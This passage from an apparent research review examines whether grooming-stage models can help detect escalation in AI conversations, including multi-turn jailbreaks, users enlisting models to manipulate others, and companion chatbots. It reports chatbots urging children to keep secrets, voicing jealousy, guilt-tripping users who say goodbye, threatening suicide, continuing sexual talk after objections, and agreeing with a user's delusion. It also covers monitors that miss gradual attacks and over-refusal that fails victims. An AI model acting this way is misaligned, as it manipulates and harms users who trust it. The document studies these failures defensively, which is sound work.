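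The guarantee also weakens when attackers change their methods. When Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Grooming detectors have the same problem if they are trained on old decoy chats and then used on offenders who behave differently.

Most of this detector's classifiers receive only the latest exchange, so the system mostly doesn't model escalation. Giving a classifier more history didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 with and without earlier turns, and including them let more attacks through in five of six datasets. Albrethsen and colleagues similarly found that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.51 when given the last five turns and 0.42 when given the whole conversation.

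History may still be useful, since these results concern fairly small models. The much better result for GPT-4o-mini on whole transcripts suggests that a detector has to be able to use the extra text. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* provides more direct evidence that history helps. Its detector, from the security company Zscaler, summarises each turn separately and then compares the summaries. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers replaced the comparison with a simple average.

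The complete Zscaler system had 95.9% precision and 92.1% recall on 14,038 conversations, and its F1 was 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose LLM. However, the Zscaler system keeps only the latest 24 turns. That may be enough to detect most attacks on models, but it would mean discarding nearly all of a typical grooming chat.

Checking answers one at a time can also miss harm. In one type of attack in the taxonomy by Mishra and colleagues, each answer is acceptable alone and the harm comes from combining them, so even the last answer may contain nothing to block. To catch these attacks, a provider has to track the information the model gave away earlier in the conversation. This has little to do with trust, isolation or any other component of grooming.

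### Using a model against another person

When someone uses a model to manipulate another person, isolation and secrecy become relevant again, because the victim has family and friends and can tell someone what is happening. The victim can also suffer lasting harm. The evidence available to a detector depends on how the offender uses the model.

If the model writes to the victim directly, the provider's log will resemble an ordinary grooming chat, and an existing grooming detector might work on it with few changes. If the user asks the model for advice or drafts, the log will contain those requests instead. They could be easier to recognise than grooming messages, because an offender who has to hide an intention from a child may state it openly to a model. They could also be harder to recognise, because an offender can present the same request as fiction or research.

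The provider may see only one stage in either case. Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting scams into first contact, trust-building and financial exploitation. In one scam operation they mapped in detail, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. Once a worker had won a victim's trust, a manager took over and got the money. If an LLM replaced only the lower-level workers, its logs would contain contact and trust-building but no request for money, so a detector that required several stages to appear would miss the scam.

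*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests whether a model can distinguish people who want to manipulate someone from people who need protection. Half of the 110 prompts are requests for help with manipulation, and the other half come from potential victims. The labels for the model's answers include isolation, emotional manipulation, financial grooming and moving the conversation to another platform. These overlap with the components of grooming, but the researchers based them on work about coercive control, persuasion and adult relationships.

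The tested system, a local AI agent built on Llama 3.2, gave harmful help in 38 of the 55 manipulation cases (69%) and in one of the 55 victim cases. A general instruction to behave safely reduced the rate in manipulation cases only to 60%. Llama 3.2 is a small, old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

Tan and colleagues then added a gate that checks each answer before releasing it. GPT-4o-mini scores the answer for harmful help and labels its tactics, and the gate replaces the answer with a refusal if the score is high or a dangerous tactic appears. No harmful help remained in the 110 cases.

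The gate was almost certain to get a perfect score, because the same model decided both which answers to block and which answers counted as harmful. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful help after the gate, which is better evidence. Human raters found harmfulness difficult to judge, though. Three of them agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.90), but much less on whether it was harmful help (0.49).

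In the main test, the gate also received information on whether each prompt came from a manipulator or a victim, and it let all answers to victims through. When Tan and colleagues removed this information, the gate blocked 38 answers to manipulators and one to a victim. The victim had asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative, and the gate misclassified the model's explanation of exclusivity and dependence as help with using such tactics.

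One mistake in 55 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. The researchers also wrote 30 harmless requests for relationship advice but didn't run the gate on the answers, so its false-positive rate on ordinary advice is unknown. A grooming detector could easily make the same kind of mistake with a parent or a frightened teenager who describes an adult's behaviour to a chatbot, and a refusal would harm these people most.

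Most of this evidence comes from single requests. Tan and colleagues also tested 40 short conversations, 20 of them with a manipulator. The system gave harmful help in six of those 20 (30%), and the gate again removed all of it. The conversations differ from the single requests in content, so the lower rate doesn't show that a longer history makes a model safer.

### Child-safety risks in a single request

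*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of risks to children. It has 500 prompts in 12 categories, none of them a request for sexual material involving children. Eight categories cover users who try to harm others, and two of these concern grooming and child exploitation. Research on grooming, including work by Lorenzo-Dus and Ringenberg, informed these two. A practitioner at a child advocacy centre reviewed prompts from relevant categories to check that they were plausible and harmful. The other four categories cover risks to children who use AI themselves.

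An answer fails if it makes the harm easier to carry out or encourages an unhealthy attachment. A model that declines a request still fails if it then offers an alternative that is just as useful to an offender. Failure rates for the seven models tested ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 overall but still failed on 47% of the prompts about online grooming and child exploitation.

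Three LLMs graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The final score is a weighted average with 70% of the weight on Claude Opus 4.6, 25% on GPT-5.4 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An answer fails at 1.7 or above. If Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 2 and the others give a 1, the score is

$$0.7\times 2 + 0.25\times 1 + 0.05\times 1 = 1.7$$

One grader can therefore fail an answer on its own, even with a low score. This grader might favour the style of the two Claude models in the test, which both did well, because the same company makes all three. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. That makes a large bias less likely, but agreement was only moderate in both cases. Grading bias probably cannot explain a difference as large as that between 2% and 58%, but a difference of a few points could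 be meaningless.

The benchmark also doesn't measure excessive caution. A program that refused every prompt passed 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore get a low failure rate by refusing to discuss grooming, even with a parent who wants to recognise it.

CAREBench contains only single requests, as Krishna-Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. A low failure rate shows that a model can respond safely when one message contains enough evidence of a risky plan, but the model might not notice the same plan if a user spread it over a week of ordinary questions. Stage models might help with this problem.

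### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a detector on the stages of grooming and tested it on conversations with AI systems. The closest work does only part of this. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) grades the level of risk in grooming chats instead of just labelling them as grooming or not, but the chats are between people. *StagePilot* (2026) uses stages to plan simulated grooming dialogues, so it generates conversations rather than detecting harmful ones. Tan and colleagues' gate applies similar categories to a model's answers, but it relies on an LLM's general abilities and not on training with grooming chats.

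In a fairly simple experiment, a researcher could take a detector trained on turns labelled with luring theory, such as SCoRL, and run it unchanged on two sets of AI conversations. The first would contain gradual attacks on a model, and the second would contain users seeking help to act against another person. Both sets would need harmless conversations of the same length and on the same topics for comparison. The second set would also need conversations in which victims ask about the same tactics.

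The detector would probably do badly on most attacks against models. Most of SCoRL's alarms in grooming chats came from sexual talk or reframing, so it might flag a harmless sexual story and miss a user gradually extracting instructions for a cyberattack. It is more likely to work when a model writes to a victim directly, because the tactics and much of the language would match its training data.

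Even if the detector trained on stages performed well on the second set, researchers would need to compare it with detectors given no information about stages to learn whether the stages had helped. The same is true for grooming chats. If the detector trained on stages was better at recognising isolation and secrecy before any openly harmful request, that would be the first direct evidence for applying grooming stages to AI conversations.

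Obtaining realistic conversations would be the hardest part, because most conversations in which offenders ask chatbots for help are in the private logs of AI companies. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues generated their prompts with LLMs and had experts review them for realism.

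## AI systems that escalate towards their users

Sometimes the AI system escalates and the user is at risk. A monitor for this problem has to read the system's replies, so a detector like DeepContext, which embeds only the user's messages, would be of little use. The stage models of grooming could suggest behaviors to look for, but companion chatbots do several of these every day with users who come to no harm.

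### Components of grooming in a companion chatbot

Trust-building is very weak evidence of escalation in companion chatbots, because people use them for their warmth. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Participants described companions that took their side, brought up small details from days earlier and had made-up life stories resembling their own. One autistic participant's companion presented itself as autistic too, with an equally unsympathetic family, and he felt this helped his mental health. If an adult sent a child the same messages, a researcher might well code them as deceptive trust development.

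Intimacy also tends to build slowly in ordinary use. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Among children who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT, only 9% did so from the first time they used it, while 34% started after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times. A gradual move from homework to private worries is therefore normal, and a detector that treated it as a warning sign would flag many children who were asking for help.

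Isolation, secrecy and sexual content are probably much better signs. Of the 1,539 children in the survey who had used an AI assistant or companion, 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted while using one. Only 5% had used one that suggested it alone really understood them, and 3% had used one that claimed to be jealous of their friends or family. Rarity alone doesn't make a behaviour a warning sign, and nobody appears to have compared harmful chatbot relationships with harmless ones, as Jeglic and colleagues did for men. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a product to urge a child to hide a romance from their parents.

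| Component of grooming | What it looks like in a companion chatbot | Value to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Victim selection | Usually absent, because the user picks the bot | None |
| Trust development | Warmth, praise, invented self-disclosure | Very low |
| Isolation | Jealousy of other people, claims that nobody else understands | High when open, low when mild |
| Secrecy | Urging a child to hide the relationship | High |
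| Desensitisation | Sexual replies | High with a minor; with an adult, depends on consent |
| Approach | Absent, because the bot can't meet anyone | None |
| Maintenance | Guilt or threats when the user wants to leave | Fairly high |

An offender who builds trust often has a later step in mind, but a chatbot can produce an isolating or sexual reply without any plan, because the reply fits the conversation so far. A monitor therefore can't assume that a chatbot's friendly early messages are part of a hidden plan.

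Isolation comes in degrees. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she wanted to go out and meet people, it encouraged her but reminded her that it would always be available. When another participant's parents disapproved of her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. A good friend could have written either message. The jealous notifications that a third participant got from her companion while visiting her boyfriend are much easier to judge.

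If a monitor has the user's age, it can detect the clearest signs in a single reply. For example, a message-level filter could catch a reply that urges a 13-year-old to keep a romance secret, without access to earlier messages. The conversation's history matters most for detecting mild isolation, because a single sympathetic remark about unfair parents means nothing, but fifty such remarks might indicate a pattern.

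### Fast harm and slow build-ups

ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI by posing as five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, the researchers chose ten popular bots that the child might like. They talked to each of the 50 bots for 15 minutes and revealed the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the bots that gave perfunctory answers and talked to the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes each.

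The researchers logged 669 harmful replies. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, all from bots with adult personas. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation, such as demanding more of the child's time. The researchers chose livelier bots, which suits a search for risks but makes the total a poor estimate of how the platform behaved overall. They don't report how many replies were harmless, so readers can't calculate what share were harmful.

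A count of single replies can't show whether escalation happened in slow stages, and some of the harmful replies appeared within minutes. The researchers raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations, and the total doesn't separate those from conversations where the bot raised them. But the group has published the full transcripts, so someone could code them turn by turn and check whether isolation, secrecy and sexual content followed any order.

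De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a single moment in conversations, when the user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps, including Character.AI, Replika and PolyBuzz. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and they examined the app's next reply. They report that the apps responded manipulatively to 37% of 1,200 farewells. The tactics included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

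They also measured whether such replies work. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, and enjoyment did not. (Most people who say goodbye probably write very little afterwards, so 14 times as much may still be a short exchange.)

Four exchanges are far too few for a slow build-up, but the pattern resembles one feature of the British police logs, in which groomers tended to open conversations and children to close them. A monitor could check for it without modelling stages, by finding goodbyes and judging the reply to each. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 expressions to find goodbyes in real chat logs. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, depending on the service, and more than half of the longest conversations did. The check would miss users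 who close the app without saying goodbye.

Only the interviews by Chen and Hiniker cover relationships that lasted for months, and in four cases between one and two years. Several participants said that their companion made the first romantic move, by flirting, suggesting a romance or proposing something like marriage. One woman's companion kept turning conversations towards sex even after she objected. When another woman wanted to end the relationship, her companion threatened suicide. Another user had based that companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so some of its possessiveness may have come from the character's description.

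These accounts are the best evidence that AI companions can escalate slowly, but they can't show how often it happens. Chen and Hiniker recruited their 16 participants, all adults, partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships. Thirteen of them shared parts of their chats, but they chose the excerpts themselves, in response to prompts about memorable moments. The reported order of events therefore depends largely on what participants remembered and chose to share.

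The survey of Australian children has the opposite strengths. It is large, and 13% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion reported some kind of controlling behaviour, most often attempts to keep them talking. But most of these children had used only assistants such as ChatGPT. A child could also report something that happened only once, so the survey doesn't show whether the behaviour escalated over time. Researchers would need complete chat histories covering months of use to find out.

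### Grooming without a groomer

Whether "grooming" is the right word here depends partly on intent. Nobody has shown that a chatbot aims at sexual contact with a minor, and if the word doesn't require that purpose, it could cover any flirtatious role-play. Calling a chatbot a groomer may also distract from the company that built it.

ParentsTogether Action instead applies the word "grooming" to conduct, such as a bot's instructions to hide a relationship. Research on people gives this some support, since Winters and colleagues chose not to require a fully conscious plan in their definition. A child who has learned to keep secrets from their parents is also harder to protect, whether a person or a program suggested the secrecy.

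A third position is that the purpose is built into the product. Chen and Hiniker argue that companies profit when users invest in a relationship, and that the companions' behaviour serves this interest at the user's expense. Kentucky's attorney general similarly alleges in a lawsuit that Character.AI designed its products to entice children in a way that puts engagement ahead of their wellbeing, as reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026).

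Companies have a commercial motive for this behaviour, but a chatbot's replies alone can't prove that a company designed it. A clingy message could come from the company's instructions, from romantic fiction in the training data or from the person who wrote the character. On Character.AI any user could publish a bot, and when ParentsTogether Action's researchers published one, it was available immediately, with no sign of a safety review. Internal documents and training records would be much better evidence of intent.

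On 28 October 2026, Australia's House of Representatives passed a bill that would require platforms to ban certain chatbot material and conduct. The ban would cover anything that simulates emotional intimacy and also fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). This wording refers to a chatbot's conduct and its effects, and doesn't mention intent. Children could still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The bill may fail in the Senate, where the opposition has said it will vote against it.

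Conduct and effect should be enough for a monitor to flag a chatbot. A detector of human grooming infers a hidden purpose from conduct, so it makes mistakes when an innocent adult behaves like an offender. When a chatbot urges a child to keep a sexual relationship secret, the reply is unacceptable whatever caused it, so the monitor doesn't need to infer a purpose. Intent still matters when a court decides how severely to punish a company.

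A chatbot's effect on a user is harder to observe than its conduct. A child's dependence on a chatbot shows in missed family meals and lost friendships, and a chat log contains only hints of these. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. This result can justify a rule about companions in general, but a monitor can't use it to identify which user is in trouble.

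### Scoring the mood of a reply

Some monitors don't use stages. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, which is designed to detect hidden escalation in children's conversations with chatbots. It estimates whether a reply is steering a conversation's emotional state in a harmful direction.

An LLM writes a reply in small pieces, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. GAUGE takes the logarithms of the probabilities for a fixed list of emotion words and averages them over the reply, which gives a vector $z$ with one number for each word on the list. GAUGE can therefore respond to words that were probable but never appeared in the reply.

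To learn which emotions signal harm, Park and colleagues used dialogues that other researchers had labelled as safe or harmful. They started with a vector of weights $\lambda$ and moved it towards $z$ after each harmful dialogue and away from $z$ after each safe one. The main score for a new reply is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lambda\cdot z}{\lVert\lambda\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

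Suppose the list had only two words, "hopeless" and "calm", and that calibration gave them weights of 0.8 and −0.6. In one reply, the average log-probabilities are −4 for "hopeless" and −8 for "calm", so "hopeless" was the more likely word. The score is $(0.8\times(-4) + (-0.6)\times(-8))/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.18. In a second reply, the two log-probabilities are swapped, and the score is about −0.45. With a threshold of zero, GAUGE would flag the first reply but not the second.

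In the main test, GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.670, a real improvement on Llama Guard 3's 0.588 but still far from reliable. Its best F1, 0.642, was only slightly above the 0.628 of HateBERT, a filter for abusive language whose AUROC of 0.508 was close to chance. HateBERT's other results suggest that about 45% of the test dialogues were harmful, in which case a program that flagged every dialogue would have had an F1 of about 0.62.

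GAUGE did far better on 299 requests that are unsuitable for children, letting through 18 (6%) while Llama Guard 3 let through 291 (97%). But Park and colleagues report no matching test on harmless questions from children, so these results don't show how often GAUGE would block those too.

The score also doesn't measure escalation directly. Park and colleagues call it "Negative Risk Shift", but the formula doesn't compare the current score with an earlier one. The conversation affects the score only because the model reads it before replying. To detect a gradual change, a developer would have to track the scores from turn to turn, perhaps with a running sum.

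Park and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that GAUGE can't distinguish harmful reinforcement from sympathy. A reply that recognises a child's despair makes words for despair more likely, whether it then comforts the child or deepens the despair. The word list also lacks slang and emojis. And because the labelled dialogues weren't about grooming, GAUGE may well overlook flattery and declarations of love, which mostly express positive emotions.

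### Drift inside the model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same questions as the default assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on this axis is high when the model is acting as the usual helpful assistant and low when it is acting as something else.

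The researchers then had other LLMs play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each kind for every pairing of model and simulated user. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

Drift made harmful answers only moderately more likely. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, measured its position on the axis, and then asked it a harmful question. The correlation between position and harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so position accounted for between 15% and 27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles put the model about equally far from the assistant, so a monitor that measures only this axis would confuse them, even though only the demon role made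 harmful answers much more common.

Some of the staged conversations closely resemble isolation. In one, a simulated user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen 3 32B and gradually withdrew from other people. The model's replies promised lasting companionship and supported the withdrawal, while the model's position on the axis slowly fell. The conversation had no sexual aim or request for secrecy, so a detector trained on sexual talk and plans to meet would probably have missed it.

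It isn't clear that the model was escalating the way an offender does. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next reply fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted how far that reply had moved from the previous one ($R^2$ of 0.10). They conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and less on the model's previous position. The model may therefore be escalating in response to the user, although the user's messages are partly responses to the model's.

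Drift can also reverse. In another test, a user told Qwen to play a broker who sold illegal stock tips, and the model complied. After several ordinary questions about investing, the model had returned to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. No stage model of grooming describes an offender returning to normal behavior in response to a practical question.

A companion chatbot would be awkward to monitor this way, because its developer wants it to play a character. Its position might be low from the first message, in which case its distance from the assistant wouldn't show whether the conversation was getting worse. A developer could measure the normal range for each character and watch for departures from it, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

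Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. If $h$ is the model's activations, $v$ is the direction of the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, they replace $h$ with

$$h + \max(\tau - h\cdot v,\; 0)\,v$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units in the direction of the assistant when the current position is 2 and changes nothing when it is 7. In the two models tested, this limit reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. When the conversation about trauma was replayed with the limit, the model was still supportive but suggested contact with other people.

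None of the three models was among the most capable at the time, and LLMs played most of the users. Lu and colleagues suggest a study with real people, which would be especially valuable because a lonely person might respond to the model differently from an LLM pretending to be lonely.

### Two models that learn to agree

Conversations between two AI systems are a good hard case for a grooming detector. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to each side. Another LLM scored the turns from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement and rebuttal. During the debates, agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688, while rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061.

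This varied by model. Grok 4.1 remained the most combative, while Nemotron agreed readily. Some models also led their partners to adopt their habits, such as flattery. Ko and Geiping describe another case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. This sequence of stages is more regular than any found in online grooming.

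Nobody appears to have run a grooming detector on such conversations, and the result would probably depend on what the detector had learned. SCoRL learned mainly from sexual talk, reframing and plans to meet, so it would have little to detect. A detector based on praise and weakening resistance might well flag them, since rebuttal fell by more than half. An LLM given a list of grooming stages might also find those stages, as Claude 3 Opus did in a harmless chat between teenagers.

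The drift in these debates shouldn't raise an alarm for grooming, because the debates involve no child and no sexual content, and neither model has a family to be cut off from. The drift may still be a fault, because anyone who set up a debate to hear both sides now hears only one. That person needs a measure of whether the two models still disagree, and would only be confused by a warning about child abuse.

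The same curve could indicate something much worse when one of the participants is a person. In one of the staged conversations by Lu and colleagues, a user came to believe that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and the model increasingly agreed, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. A detector that uses only the shape of the curve can't distinguish this dangerous rise in agreement from a harmless one between two programs.

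Debates like these could supply some of the long, harmless conversations that tests of grooming detectors lack. Two models can produce thousands of them without exposing anyone's private information. A detector trained on them might learn to recognise machine-written text rather than grooming, so they would be better for measuring false alarms than for training.

### Who started it

A conversation can become sexual because the user wanted it to. In the Australian survey, 4% of the teenagers who had used an AI assistant or companion had chatted with one about kissing or sex, but Herbert and colleagues don't know who had brought up the subject. The product should not continue such a conversation with a child whoever started it, but with an adult it matters a great deal whether the user wanted it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants chose an app because it could produce explicit pictures,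 while another kept objecting to sexual messages she had never wanted.

A monitor for adult users should therefore look at how the system responds to an objection. It could check whether the user asked for sexual content, whether they later refused it, and whether the system continued after the refusal. Continuing after a refusal resembles the management of resistance that Powell and colleagues found in the Australian police logs. This is probably the most useful idea to borrow from grooming research, because it doesn't depend on stages, intent or sexual vocabulary.

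### Harm with no sexual aim

Stage models of grooming describe a path towards sexual abuse, but much of the harm that people attribute to chatbots is of other kinds. ParentsTogether Action logged 669 harmful replies, and more than half of them (373) fell outside the category of grooming and sexual exploitation. Horwitz reports that Kentucky's complaint includes chats from 2025 in which bots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. According to the complaint, at least some of those users were children, although it is unclear how the chats came about.

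The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists further concerns from a group of 40 attorneys general, including encouragement to use illegal drugs and to hide content from parents. Because secrecy appears in that list alongside non-sexual harms, a monitor could take secrecy and isolation from models of grooming as general warning signs without assuming that they lead towards abuse. It would still need separate checks for self-harm and eating disorders, which have their own vocabulary and often appear in a single message.

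### Memory across sessions

Slow escalation may take weeks, but most of the tests described here lasted no more than an hour. De Freitas and colleagues ended their conversations after four exchanges, and Lu and colleagues after 15 turns. AI companions can carry a relationship from one session to the next. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants logged in again after several years, her companion greeted her as if it had missed her. A monitor that starts afresh with every session could not compare a conversation with earlier ones.

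A developer could fix this by keeping a running record for each user. For a child, that would be a file on their loneliness, family conflicts and sexual curiosity, held by the company whose product is under suspicion. Such records can also become part of a dispute over the company's sale, as Character.AI's chat histories have. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December it announced a buyer for its platform. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have objected over the chat histories. The histories come from about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors.

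The company has answered part of the objection. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18, but will receive adults' chat histories so that existing users can continue their conversations. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. The adults' chat histories could also show whether companions escalate slowly, but researchers would need users' consent and strict protection for the data to study them.

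### Changing the model

A developer who finds that a model isolates its users can change the model in every conversation at once, while police have to stop human offenders one at a time. The developer can also replay the same user messages through the new version and compare the replies, as Lu and colleagues did, whereas nobody can rerun a conversation with a human offender to see what a small change would have done.

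A grooming detector has to catch individual cases, because each one it misses may leave a child in danger. When an AI system is the one escalating, its developer can instead check a sample of conversations, estimate how often a harmful behaviour occurs, and fix the system itself. The behaviour may also be common enough to keep false alarms manageable. If 37% of the system's replies to a goodbye are manipulative, about 91% of the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would be correct. Developers would still need alarms for cases where a child is in immediate danger.

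Decoys are useful here too, because a developer can run them before releasing a product and in far greater numbers than volunteers could manage. CAREBench already tests answers to children, but only with single requests. Longer tests could have a simulated child return for many sessions, talk about friends, try to leave, and refuse sexual topics. The developer could then measure how often the system discouraged the friendships or ignored the refusals.

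Regulators have found that companies often don't take much simpler steps. In 2026 eSafety reported on four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had robust age checks, relying instead on app store ratings or users' stated ages. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators, and neither checked for harmful material across all the models it used. A monitor that treats sexual content as a warning sign only with minors can't work without a reliable way to identify which users are minors.

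Character.AI has since introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat for under-18s. This is blunt, but it does more to prevent escalation towards children than any detector could, as long as the age checks work. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour described in Kentucky's complaint after the company had added safety measures, and couldn't. One journalist's attempts are weak evidence of safety, but results from 2025 may not describe the current product.

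The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the states' concern that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.
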